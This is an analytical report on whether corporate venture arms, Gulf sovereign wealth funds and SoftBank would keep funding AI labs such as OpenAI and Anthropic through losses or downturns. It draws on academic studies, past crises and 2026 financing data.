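The management scholar Rita McGrath wondered whether ordinary companies would be far worse than professional investors at ending losing investments. The gap of two to four months suggests that they are only a little worse. Guler's result also makes it harder to judge a strategic investor's motives from its behaviour. A cloud company that joined a lab's fifth round on poor terms might be protecting its cloud sales, or it might be making the same mistake as a venture fund with no sales to protect.

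### What a promise of patience costs

Patient investors may be less willing to fund the most radical projects. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, explains why. Investors who can stop funding a project after bad news can afford to try ideas that will probably fail because, unlike investors who have promised to continue, they don't have to keep paying for the failures.

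Suppose a first test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of going well. If it does, another $10 million will produce $40 million, a gain of $30 million on the second stage. If the test goes badly, another $10 million will produce only $4 million, a loss of $6 million. For an investor who stops after a bad test, the project is worth, in millions of dollars,

0.1 × 30 − 2 = 1.

An investor who has promised to continue also pays for the second stage in the other 90% of cases:

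0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 6 − 2 = −4.4.

The patient investor should refuse this project even if the founders offer it the whole company. If the test had a 60% chance of going well, both investors would fund the project, which would be worth $16 million to the one who can stop and $13.6 million to the one who can't. Founders of a fairly safe project can therefore give up some of its value to get a patient investor, but those with a very risky project may not find one.

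A side benefit can change this. A chip maker that expected more than $4.4 million of extra profit from the radical project could promise to continue and still gain overall. It would then fit the first view of strategic investors, as both patient and willing to back a project that is unlikely to succeed.

### How long venture arms last

A start-up can also lose a patient investor when the parent company closes its venture arm. By the early 1970s, more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies had tried corporate venturing, according to Gompers and Lerner. The market for new share listings collapsed in 1973, and companies cut back their programmes. The typical programme from that first wave lasted only four years.

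The second wave peaked in 1986, when corporate funds managed $2 billion, nearly 12% of all venture capital. Share prices crashed the following year. By 1992 a third of the programmes had closed, and the corporate share of venture capital had dropped to 5%. Independent funds also struggled to raise money, but companies withdrew faster.

That fall in share supports the view that strategic investors cut back in a downturn. But the figures measure money under management, so they don't directly show who was funding start-ups' new rounds.

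Companies returned to venture investing in the 1990s, retreated after the internet crash of 2000, and then came back. By the end of 2011 they accounted for 15% of venture investment, about twice their long-run average, according to Chemmanur and colleagues. They retreated again in 2022 and 2023, when funding for start-ups of all kinds fell.

Gompers and Lerner compared how long corporate and independent investors kept investing, using 19,099 investments that 855 of them made between 1983 and 1994. For each investor, they divided the time between its first and last investments by the time between its first investment and the end of the data. An investor that made its first investment at the start of 1990 and its last at the start of 1992 was active for two of a possible five years, or 40%.

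| Average | Independent funds | All corporate investors | Corporate investors with a strategic focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of investments | 43.5 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Years from first to last investment | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Share of possible time active | 72% | 35% | 56% |

Gompers and Lerner counted a corporate venture arm as strategically focused if at least half of its investments were closely related to the parent's business. Focused arms lasted much longer than unfocused ones, and about as long as independent funds after adjusting for when each investor had started. But the unfocused arms may also have had less independence and worse pay, so focus itself may not explain the difference.

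Corporate investors generally paid more for shares than other investors did, but expected benefits to the parent company's own business did not seem to be the reason. The premium was no larger for start-ups closest to that business, where those benefits should have been greatest. Gompers and Lerner suggest that companies were better at spotting overpriced shares in industries they knew. A high price may therefore reflect an investor's inexperience, even when the investment has an obvious benefit for the parent company.

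Companies have sometimes also closed venture arms that made good returns. Xerox set up a venture fund in 1988 to make use of technology from its own laboratories, and closed it in 1996, earlier than planned, despite excellent returns.

### Why parents close them

Companies have often closed their venture arms for reasons unrelated to the start-ups. Gompers and Lerner report that new executives saw the arms as their predecessors' pet projects, and that companies under financial pressure shut loss-making units to improve their reported earnings. Many programmes also had conflicting aims, such as learning about new technology and earning high returns. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Resolving Muddled Objectives in Corporate Venture Capital*, which draws on 59 of the most active arms, warns that a mismatch between an arm's aims and its parent's expectations is likely to be fatal.

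Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* covers 381 corporate venture arms that American public companies opened between 1980 and 2006. The median arm lasted about four years. Of the 329 that had closed, 46% lasted three years or less and 27% lasted at least ten. If the 52 still active are included, 40% of all the arms closed within three years. Arms that lasted eight years typically went four years in a row without a new investment, so even an open arm might not be investing.

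Ma found that companies tended to open venture arms when their own research was faltering. A one-standard-deviation fall in the number of new patents raised the chance of opening an arm that year by about 26%. A similar fall in patent quality, measured by citations from later patents, raised it by 34%. Companies then tended to close their arms as their own research recovered. A company whose patent output had doubled since it opened its arm was roughly 28% more likely to close it in any given year.

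On this account, a company invests in start-ups to learn from them, and stops when it has learned enough. The investments' results do not explain why venture arms close. Among arms that lasted three years or less, 57% of the investments with a known outcome ended in a sale or a listing, the same rate as for arms that lasted ten years or more. A change of chief executive did not predict closure either, which casts some doubt on the idea that the arms are chief executives' pet projects.

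Market conditions could still explain some of the pattern. Many companies opened venture arms during the internet boom, and those that closed them a few years later did so during a slump. Ma's analysis of closures controls for the parent's size, profitability, debt and research spending, but this may not fully separate the effect of a recovery in research from that of a fall in technology shares.

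Gompers and Lerner doubted that companies use venture arms as a temporary way to cope with new technology, because the strategic arms in their data lasted the longest. But a strategic arm can outlast arms without a strategic focus and still be temporary. The lesson for start-ups from both studies is that a corporate backer may leave because its parent's needs have changed, even if the start-up is doing well.

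### Patient with a company but not with the arm

A simple calculation shows how closures can cancel out patience. Suppose an independent fund would support a struggling company for two and a half years, and a venture arm would do so for T years if it stayed open. If arms close at a constant rate λ, the average length of the arm's support is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ.

If half of all arms close within four years, λ is about 0.17. An arm that would otherwise support the company for three years then has a 41% chance of closing before the three years are over. On average it provides 2.3 years of support, slightly less than the independent fund.

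This exaggerates the effect in one way, by assuming that the independent fund never runs out of money. The observed average of 2.62 years for corporate investors also includes companies that lost support because an investment arm closed, so an arm that stays open may be more patient than that. But a closure affects every company in the arm's portfolio at once, and it may come in a slump, when other investors are hardest to find.

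Companies can also gain from a start-up that fails. Zhang (2025) finds in *From Failure to Innovation* that failed start-ups with corporate backers often held patents in fields that were new to the parent company, and that parents later built on this knowledge. Ma similarly finds that after investing in a start-up, a parent became more likely to cite the start-up's patents in its own, by 25 percentage points if the start-up succeeded and 13 points if it failed.

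De Bettignies and Chemla argue in a theoretical paper, *Corporate Venture Capital*, that a company has another advantage over a venture fund when a start-up fails, because it can profit by hiring the founders or funding them again. Microsoft did something similar in 2024, when it hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI lab it had invested in.

These benefits make it easier for a corporate investor to accept a loss, but they can also make the investor less willing to prevent one. If a company can get half of its side benefit by hiring a failed lab's researchers, it gains only the other half by keeping the lab in business. A strategic investor could then reduce the number of contenders by letting the lab fail, while an investor with no use for the researchers might keep funding the lab in the hope of saving the value of its shares.

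### From start-ups to frontier labs

Most of this research concerns small stakes in many young companies. A parent could lose any one of them without much effect on its accounts. The investments in frontier labs are few and very large, and they come directly from the parent's balance sheet. At OpenAI's recent rate of loss, two extra months of support would cost more than $7 billion. A company that readily accepts the loss of a start-up might be much less willing to pay that.

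The findings about managers' pay apply poorly here for the same reason. Top executives decide on investments of this size, and their rewards depend on the parent's share price. Companies like Amazon also have large stakes and cloud contracts to protect, which gives them a reason for patience that the typical parent of a venture arm didn't have.

Amazon, Google and Nvidia also invest close to their own business, as the more durable corporate venture arms did. But those arms were only about as durable as independent funds, so the research gives no reason to expect strategic focus alone to keep a company investing long after venture funds have stopped.

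Ma's explanation for closures suggests that if Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in labs partly to make up for weaknesses in their own models, they may lose interest when those models catch up, even if AI is booming. Long cloud contracts would still give them a reason to care about a lab's survival, though Microsoft could collect OpenAI's payments without buying more OpenAI shares.

The failure measure is not yet much use for judging the largest investors in AI, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has failed. Microsoft and Amazon have both backed their labs for longer than the average corporate venture arm supported a failing start-up, but those labs were rising in value, and most venture funds would have been glad to support them too.

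## Whether Gulf sovereign funds would keep paying in a downturn

A Gulf government that needs cash can draw on its sovereign fund, just as a company can close its venture arm. But the Gulf funds are far larger than any venture arm, and several of them bought heavily in past slumps. Abu Dhabi's funds look the most likely to keep financing AI labs through a downturn, because the emirate has large savings and can balance its budget at a modest oil price. Saudi Arabia's fund looks the least likely, because its government needs a high oil price to balance its budget and already wants more of the fund's money spent at home.

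### Six funds and who controls them

The last column of the table compares each fund's assets with a year of OpenAI's losses, about $44 billion at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

| Fund | Assets, $bn | Who chairs it | Main links to AI | A year of OpenAI's losses, as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX's first fund (Abu Dhabi) | 49 | Sheikh Tahnoon, national security adviser | OpenAI, SpaceX | 89% |
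| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | 385 | Sheikh Mansour, vice-president of the Emirates | Founding partner of MGX | 11% |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | about 1,100 | Sheikh Tahnoon | Mostly listed shares and outside funds | 4% |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | about 550 | The central bank governor | Anthropic, xAI | 8% |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia | 925 | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | SpaceX; the AI company HUMAIN | 5% |
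| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | about 1,000 | The finance minister | Data centres | 4% |

ADIA does not disclose its assets, so The National (2026) uses an estimate by Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks state investors. The Qatari and Kuwaiti figures are also outside estimates.

Even Abu Dhabi invests through several funds with different leaders. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs ADIA and MGX and leads the council that reviews the performance of the emirate's biggest funds, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026). But his brother chairs Mubadala, and his nephew, the crown prince, runs a newer fund called L'imad. L'imad absorbed ADQ, another large state fund, in January, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026).

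Sheikh Tahnoon could in principle ask ADIA to support the labs that MGX has backed. A large rescue would be unusual for ADIA, which has spent almost fifty years spreading its money across shares, bonds, property and private companies. But it is becoming more interested in private companies. *The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority ups hedge fund stakes* (Warner, 2026) reports that ADIA now aims to hold up to 20% of its assets in private equity, compared with 12% to 17% a year earlier. Twenty percent would be about $220 billion.

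Some of these funds' AI investments bring the labs no money. In 2024 Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the cash went to FTX's creditors. Kuwait's main AI investment is in infrastructure. BlackRock announced in 2025 that the Kuwait Investment Authority had joined its AI Infrastructure Partnership, which also includes MGX and pays for data centres.

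### What outside investors change at MGX

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi came up with the idea for MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, and that MGX now aims to manage more than $100 billion. Its first fund beat its $45 billion target, and Dina reports that the money came from other sovereign funds in the region, pension funds around the world and large institutions. Most Gulf funds, by contrast, invest only their government's money.

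A private fund like this usually has a manager, here MGX, and investors who each promise a sum. The manager asks for the money in stages as it finds investments. It has a legal duty to act for all the investors, and often needs an investor committee's approval when its own interests conflict with theirs. MGX has not published its terms, but pension funds would normally insist on similar terms.

These duties matter because outside money makes a bad deal more tempting for Abu Dhabi. Suppose Abu Dhabi takes the chip maker's place in the first example, paying $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion to gain a side benefit of $3 billion. If the emirate pays alone, it comes out $1 billion ahead. If it supplies only a fifth of the fund, its part of the $2 billion loss on the shares is $400 million and it comes out $2.6 billion ahead, while the other investors lose $1.6 billion. In the earlier notation,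 with *a* as Abu Dhabi's share of the fund, its gain is

S − a(I − R).

The smaller *a* is, the more Abu Dhabi gains from a deal that loses money. A duty to the other investors forbids such deals, but those investors would struggle to prove a breach because nobody knows what a lab's shares will be worth. The need to raise another fund may restrain MGX more. If it wants to reach $100 billion, it will probably have to ask many of the same investors again.

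The duty also allows deals that both please a government and look profitable. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance alongside OpenAI and SpaceX among the fund's 14 companies. Nagraj notes that MGX took its TikTok stake through a joint venture that helped keep the platform running in the United States. The deal solved a political problem for Washington and may also earn MGX's investors a good return.

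If the fund's duties to its outside investors did prevent a rescue, Abu Dhabi could still pay for one directly. MGX invests outsiders' money alongside that of its Abu Dhabi backers, so the backers could put in more even if the fund put in nothing.

In one respect, the fund's structure makes its money more dependable in a slump. Investors who have promised money usually face heavy penalties if they refuse to pay, so a manager that raised its fund in a boom can still spend it after the boom ends. But in the 2008 financial crisis, some investors in private funds ran so short of cash that they pressed managers to delay asking for the money they had promised.

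MGX's budget is small compared with what the labs need. The fund plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. OpenAI lost more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and MGX's budget also has to cover data centres and chip companies.

### Oil income, savings and needs at home

Energy sales have long provided between half and nearly nine-tenths of Gulf governments' revenue, writes Patterson, in *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Economists measure this dependence with the break-even oil price, at which a government's revenue covers its spending. Let G be its yearly spending, N its revenue from other sources, and Q the number of barrels it exports. If the government collects the full price of each barrel, it breaks even at

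(G − N) / Q.

A state that spends $100 billion, collects $40 billion from other sources and exports a billion barrels needs $60 a barrel.

In 2025 the IMF estimated that the oil price needed to balance the government's budget was roughly $45 a barrel for Qatar, $50 for the Emirates, $80 for Kuwait and $90 for Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg's economists put the Saudi figure above $110 when they included PIF's spending on domestic projects. If an AI bust caused a recession and oil fell to $55, Abu Dhabi and Qatar could therefore still cover their spending, while Kuwait and Saudi Arabia would have to borrow, cut spending or use savings. Saudi Arabia normally exports about seven million barrels a day, so a price $35 below break-even could cost its budget up to $89 billion a year, nearly a tenth of PIF's assets.

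A fund's total assets are a poor guide to what it could pay at short notice. TRENDS MENA points out that some Gulf funds hold many listed shares and government bonds, which they can sell quickly, while others have more in infrastructure and private companies. ADIA holds mostly assets it can sell quickly. PIF has large stakes in Saudi companies and unfinished building projects, and in late 2023 it held only about $15 billion in cash.

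Kuwait keeps its savings in two funds managed by the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA). The government can spend the General Reserve Fund on its budget, but it needs a new law to withdraw money from the much larger Future Generations Fund. In 2020 the General Reserve Fund almost ran out of cash, although KIA managed more than $500 billion in total. The rule was awkward for the government, but it helps anyone who relies on KIA as a foreign investor, because the government can't easily withdraw most of the money KIA manages.

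ADIA has no such protection. It must provide money to the Abu Dhabi government when needed, and says this has happened rarely, usually when commodity prices were very low or had been low for a long time. An AI bust that lowered the oil price could create those conditions. But ADIA could give its government $50 billion and still have more than $1 trillion left.

### The war of 2026

The war with Iran tested the funds' ability to pay in a way that break-even prices did not predict. Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, stopped much of the region's oil and gas from reaching buyers. If exports halve, the state in the example needs $120 a barrel instead of $60 to balance its budget. Oil reached $120 in March 2026, according to Zawya's *Iran war and AI boom drive wild ride on global markets*, so that state would only just have broken even at the wartime peak.

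Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have pipelines that carry some of their oil to ports outside the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwait and Qatar have none, and Qatar ships its gas through the strait as well. A low break-even price protects a government against cheap energy but not against a blockade. Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026) reports that Qatar's fund, QIA, was the only one of the Gulf's five biggest spenders to slow its investing between March and May. Qatar's dependence on the strait probably explains why QIA slowed even though its government had the lowest break-even price of the four countries.

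Together the five funds spent almost $26 billion in those three months, a faster rate than over the previous five years. *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026) puts the total for Gulf funds in the first half of the year at nearly $54 billion. Mubadala accounted for $15.2 billion of this, according to Zawya's *UAE's Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026*.

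The record looks less impressive compared with the whole of 2025, when the seven largest Gulf funds invested $119 billion, or about $60 billion per half-year. But nearly $29 billion of that went to PIF's purchase of the games company Electronic Arts. Without that deal, the 2025 pace was about $45 billion per half-year, so by that measure the funds did invest faster during the war.

Much of the money Gulf funds invested during the war did not go to AI labs. The National (2026) reports that after the war began, PIF put $6.1 billion into emerging markets and $2.4 billion into developed ones, while ADIA put in $3.3 billion and $1.6 billion respectively. PIF spent nearly all of its emerging-market total on one Chinese game developer.

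The war also raised the Gulf governments' costs. Patterson cites an April estimate that repairs to energy infrastructure would cost more than $25 billion, and expects governments to bring some money home for repairs and defence. She doubts that Gulf investment in America will stop. If it shrinks, though, she sees no other state investors ready to provide as much, because the funds of Japan, Norway and Singapore are smaller in total or invest differently. American cloud companies might then have to borrow more.

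### Who sold American shares

In late May Wallstreetcn reported that an Abu Dhabi fund was selling billions of dollars of American shares, under a headline suggesting that even rich backers were short of money. The fund may have been Mubadala, which sold $1.9 billion of shares in the American chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries that month, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*.

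A shortage of cash is not the most likely reason for the May sale. Mubadala got more than twice the share price it had received in March, when it sold another $1.2 billion of the shares, and it kept 73% of the company, worth roughly $35 billion at the May price. The two sales together raised about a fifth of what Mubadala invested in the first half of the year. A need for cash is a more plausible reason for the March sale, because the war had just begun and shares were falling, but Mubadala could also have planned that sale earlier.

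Mubadala's remaining holdings are also hard to interpret. EnterpriseAM's *Tale of two funds* presents a 25% rise in the value of Mubadala's American shares, to $20.5 billion at the end of March, as a sign that it was buying while PIF sold. But GlobalFoundries must have made up most of that total, so the rise could have come largely from that company's share price.

PIF's American shares fell from $23.8 billion in June 2025 to $12 billion in March 2026. More than nine-tenths of the fall came before the end of 2025, so the war cannot have caused most of it. PIF had other reasons to cut back, including its heavy spending on new cities and resorts in Saudi Arabia. In April its governor said it would reduce international investments from 30% of its portfolio to 20%, a cut of about $93 billion on assets of $925 billion. PIF also decided to stop funding LIV Golf, a professional tour on which it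 had spent billions.

AI seems to have escaped these cuts. TMTPost's *沙特主权基金PIF披露美股持仓，SpaceX、艺电等为主要投资标的* reports that PIF's American filing showed $26.3 billion of shares in SpaceX, xAI's parent, in June 2026. The filing does not give the price PIF paid, and PIF may have bought some of the shares earlier, since older private stakes first became visible when SpaceX listed that month. But Wallstreetcn reported that the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds were spending billions in the SpaceX offering, when two of the three countries had no pipeline around the blockade.

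Officials said throughout that nothing had changed. In May a Mubadala executive told investors that "the strategy does not change", according to Bloomberg's *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms’ Addiction to Mideast Money* (2026). In December the fund's deputy chief executive said it would keep its focus on the United States, where it has 44% of its portfolio, and called trying to time every market move a "recipe for disaster" (Nagraj, *Timing every market move would be 'recipe for disaster' for Mubadala*, 2026). A fund that needs foreign partners would say this even if it were short of money.

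### What the funds did in earlier slumps

The war did not test whether Gulf funds would keep supporting a lab if their governments' income and the lab's shares fell together, because AI shares rose strongly after the market's fall in March. Funds would find that support much harder to maintain if both fell.

| Period | Gulf energy income | Technology shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Fell | Fell |
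| 2014–2016 | Fell | Rose overall |
| 2020 | Fell | Fell for weeks, then rose |
| 2022 | Rose | Fell |
| 2026 war | Fell in several states | Fell in March, then rose |

The 2008 financial crisis is the most useful precedent. Banks needed money that ordinary investors were reluctant to provide, and three Gulf states supplied some of it.

The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) bought $7.5 billion of Citigroup securities in November 2007, when the bank was already losing money on mortgages. The securities paid 11% a year, but ADIA had to exchange them later for Citigroup shares at $31.83 or more each. When the exchanges began in March 2010, the shares traded at about $4. Arbitrators rejected ADIA's request to cancel the deal or award it damages.

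KIA invested $3 billion in Citigroup and $2 billion in Merrill Lynch two months after ADIA's purchase. It sold the Citigroup stake for $4.1 billion in December 2009, after negotiating better terms. By then, the Kuwaiti government had also used KIA to support share prices in Kuwait and help rescue a local bank.

Qatar invested in the British bank Barclays in June 2008 and again in the autumn, weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. In the second deal Barclays raised up to £7.3 billion, mostly from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and so avoided a government rescue. No contract obliged either to pay, and few financial investors were offering such sums. But the terms were harsh. Some of the securities paid 14% a year, and Barclays promised Qatar £322 million in fees over the two deals. An Abu Dhabi state company that later merged with Mubadala sold its Barclays shares in June 2009, making a profit of about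 £1.5 billion in seven months.

Gulf investors did put money in, but they charged a lot for it, and one of them sold its stake as soon as the price recovered. A bold investor who wanted only returns would have done the same. A lab in trouble could probably find Gulf money too, if its owners were willing to sell shares very cheaply.

When oil fell from about $115 a barrel in 2014 to less than $30 in early 2016, Saudi Arabia used up roughly $200 billion of its central bank's reserves. It also began to invest much more abroad, because cheap oil had persuaded its leaders that the country needed other sources of income. PIF, until then mainly a domestic investor, bought $3.5 billion of shares in Uber in June 2016, and later that year promised up to $45 billion to a technology fund run by SoftBank. A fall in oil income can therefore make a government more willing to invest in technology, even though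 it has less money to invest.

In 2017, four Arab states cut off trade and travel with Qatar, and depositors withdrew money from its banks. The Qatar Investment Authority brought about $20 billion home to support the banks.

During the 2020 pandemic, PIF bought shares in Boeing, Citigroup, Facebook and Disney while prices were low. The Saudi government gave it $40 billion from the central bank's reserves that spring, and soon afterwards tripled the sales tax to repair the budget. The crown prince was evidently willing to impose costs at home to invest abroad. But PIF sold many of the shares within months, so it was seeking a quick gain rather than providing patient support. Mubadala also took advantage of the slump, investing about $29 billion over the year.

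Gulf funds invested about twice as much in 2022 as in 2021, by Global SWF's count, even though technology shares fell by about a third. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed oil above $100 a barrel, so the funds had plenty of cash as well as being willing to invest.

### Two companies that kept receiving Gulf money

GlobalFoundries is the closest precedent for a Gulf-funded AI lab. It began in March 2009, when AMD, a chip designer that was losing money, moved its factories into a new company with Abu Dhabi as the main investor. The factories needed billions of dollars of new equipment every few years. Abu Dhabi kept paying until the company went public in 2021, despite several changes of management and a loss of about $1.4 billion in 2020 alone.

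In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next generation of advanced chips, which would have cost billions more, and concentrated on older designs that still sold well. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC continued to compete at the frontier. Abu Dhabi's patience as an owner had kept GlobalFoundries in business for twelve years, but the company still gave up making the most advanced chips. An AI lab with the same owner could likewise survive by serving customers with the models it already had.

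PIF has been at least as patient with Lucid, an American maker of electric cars. It first invested more than $1 billion in 2018 and had put in roughly $8 billion by late 2024, although Lucid lost money every year. According to TMTPost, PIF's ordinary shares in Lucid were worth $1.18 billion in June 2026, not counting its preferred shares. Lucid also built a car factory in Saudi Arabia, and a side benefit like that could justify investing again.

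The comparison with Lucid suggests that a Gulf state would support a lab for longer if the lab built something in that state. But a failed lab's data centre in Abu Dhabi would still be useful to other tenants, so the emirate might be able to keep most of the benefit without saving the lab.

### Research on state investors

These cases could be exceptions, so studies of many deals are a useful check. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013), in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, examined 2,662 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds were more likely to invest abroad when foreign share prices were high, and at home when domestic prices were high. Funds with politicians involved in their management favoured investments at home and tended to buy into industries whose shares were expensive relative to profits. Those valuations typically fell over the next year.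 Funds that used outside managers bought into cheaper industries, whose valuations then rose.

This makes it less likely that the funds would help a lab in a slump, because investors who follow prices up are likely to hold back when prices fall. Rulers or ministers chair five of the six main Gulf funds, and someone in a closely equivalent position chairs Qatar's. But the data end before the 2008 crisis, when Qatar in particular bought while prices were falling. MGX has also done very well so far from buying Anthropic shares at prices that many investors thought too high.

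State money may also make the companies that receive it perform worse. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 sovereign purchases of listed shares with 5,975 by private investors. Share prices rose by about 1% when a sovereign fund's investment became public, compared with about 5% for a private investor's. This gap was larger when the fund took board seats, or when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Over the following three years, sales growth and return on assets fell at the companies with sovereign investors.

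The result does not show why performance declined. Managers might have relaxed because they expected a rich state to cover their losses, as the theory of the soft budget constraint predicts, or politicians might have pushed them towards unprofitable projects. Gulf funds hold small stakes in the leading labs and have little formal control over them, so political interference is less of a risk at those labs than at many of the companies in the study.

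These studies mostly describe an older kind of sovereign investor. *The Rise of State-Owned Investors* (Megginson, Lopez and Malik, 2021) reports that by 2020 sovereign and public pension funds together managed about $27 trillion and had become some of the most important investors in private companies. A fund can sell listed shares in a day but may have to hold private ones for years, so it could look patient simply because it couldn't sell.

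Lenders seem to expect sovereign funds to help companies in trouble. Bertoni and Lugo (2014) found that the price of insurance against a company failing to repay its debts fell on average after a sovereign fund invested in the company. A Gulf stake could therefore make borrowing cheaper for a lab before the lab needed a rescue.

The expectation that Gulf investors will keep paying can do damage if it is wrong. In late 2022 the Saudi National Bank, whose largest shareholder is PIF, bought nearly 10% of the struggling Swiss bank Credit Suisse, and QIA increased its stake to almost 7%. In March 2023 a reporter asked the Saudi bank's chairman whether it would put in more money. He said "absolutely not", explaining that a larger stake would bring extra regulation. Credit Suisse shares fell by about a quarter that day, and within the week the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS.

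## SoftBank's borrowed bet on OpenAI

Gulf funds mostly invest money that their governments already have, whereas SoftBank has borrowed much of the $64.6 billion it has put into OpenAI. How long it keeps backing OpenAI therefore depends on its lenders as well as on its founder, Masayoshi Son. By early December 2026, two months after SoftBank made the last payment it had promised OpenAI, the cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default was at its highest since 2009.

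### What SoftBank owns and what Son wants

Son founded SoftBank in 1981 to distribute software, and later bought phone companies. He made his most famous investment in 2000, when he paid $20 million for a stake in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The stake was eventually worth tens of billions of dollars. SoftBank's holdings were worth about $512 billion at the end of June 2026, after subtracting loans against particular shares, according to SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). The chip designer Arm made up 60% of that and OpenAI about 18%.

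Son has said he wants SoftBank to become the leading provider of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he expects within about a decade. According to IT之家's *孙正义大手笔加码AI投资，曝软银寻求向海湾投资者募资千亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, he in July compared people who condemn AI to someone spitting at the sky, but has since admitted that AI could be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. His finance chief's explanation, in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, is that companies faced "defining choices" about which partners to work with.

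These reasons mostly amount to a very high estimate of R, the financial return. If Son is right about superintelligence, that return alone justifies buying the shares, without any side benefit.

He also has an investment record to protect. SoftBank holds OpenAI through its second Vision Fund, which it mostly finances itself. By June the fund had gained $21.3 billion since it began, but SoftBank's gain on OpenAI alone was $45 billion, so the fund's other investments had lost more than $20 billion in total.

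### How $64.6 billion bought 13%

SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI by December 2025 and owned 11% of the company, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). In February 2026 SoftBank promised another $30 billion, which it paid in equal parts in April, July and October.

The new shares were much more expensive. The 2026 round valued OpenAI at $852 billion including the $122 billion of new money, so SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company. Other investors were buying new shares too, which reduced SoftBank's original 11% to about 9.4%. Its final stake was therefore

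0.11 × 730/852 + 30/852 ≈ 0.13,

where $730 billion is OpenAI's value before the new money.

Across all its payments, SoftBank invested in OpenAI at an average valuation of about $497 billion. Singh reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September, before the last payment. That is a large gain on paper, but SoftBank helped set the price by joining the 2026 round.

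### Where the money came from

SoftBank first raised money by selling shares it owned. In October 2025 it sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It sold another $2 billion of listed shares between April and June 2026.

For most of the money promised in 2026, it turned to lenders.

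| When | Source | Amount, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Bridge loan from more than 30 institutions | up to 40 |
| August 2026 | Loan linked to OpenAI shares | 10 |
| September 2026 | Two-year loan from about 20 banks | 11.9 |
| September 2026 | Bonds in dollars and euros | 11.1 |
| July to September 2026 | Extra borrowing against Arm shares | 5 |

A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term money, so adding up the table would count some of the funding twice. SoftBank planned to repay the last $25.9 billion of its bridge loan in September, six months early, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Repaying early would remove the risk of having to replace such a large loan in March 2027, but the longer-term money was expensive.

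SoftBank's $11.1 billion bond sale was the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). High-yield or "junk" bonds come from borrowers that rating agencies consider riskier, and S&P rates SoftBank one step below investment grade. The bonds yielded up to 9.75%. If SoftBank borrowed at that rate to buy OpenAI shares and let the interest build up for five years, the shares would have to rise 59% for it to break even. That would value OpenAI at about $1.36 trillion, or more if it issued new shares.

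The $10 billion loan was harder to arrange. Several lenders balked in the spring because OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly and are hard to value, and SoftBank cut its target to as little as $6 billion. In July it returned to the original amount and offered to guarantee the debt itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). Under the final agreement, Singh explains, the formal collateral is the borrower's cash account, not the OpenAI shares. But if those shares fall far enough, SoftBank may have to add cash or repay the loan. The contract therefore creates wrong-way risk, because OpenAI would probably want more money from SoftBank at the same time.

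The lenders' objections also matter for the race, because SoftBank put cautious lenders' money into OpenAI shares, and some of that money might never have reached the lab otherwise. Banks that would not lend against OpenAI shares alone were willing to consider it if SoftBank took the risk, and buyers of SoftBank's bonds could earn a fixed return without betting directly on OpenAI.

SoftBank raised a record $56.5 billion between July and September, according to Reuters figures in 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损70亿美元，数据中心与融资成本施压* (2026). Its financing costs for the quarter more than doubled to ¥462 billion (about $2.9 billion).

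### OpenAI's investor and landlord

SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy, is due to build and own an eight-gigawatt data centre complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI is also the tenant of a SoftBank-backed site in Texas. If OpenAI failed, SoftBank could lose its shares and its main tenant while having to put up more cash for the $10 billion loan.

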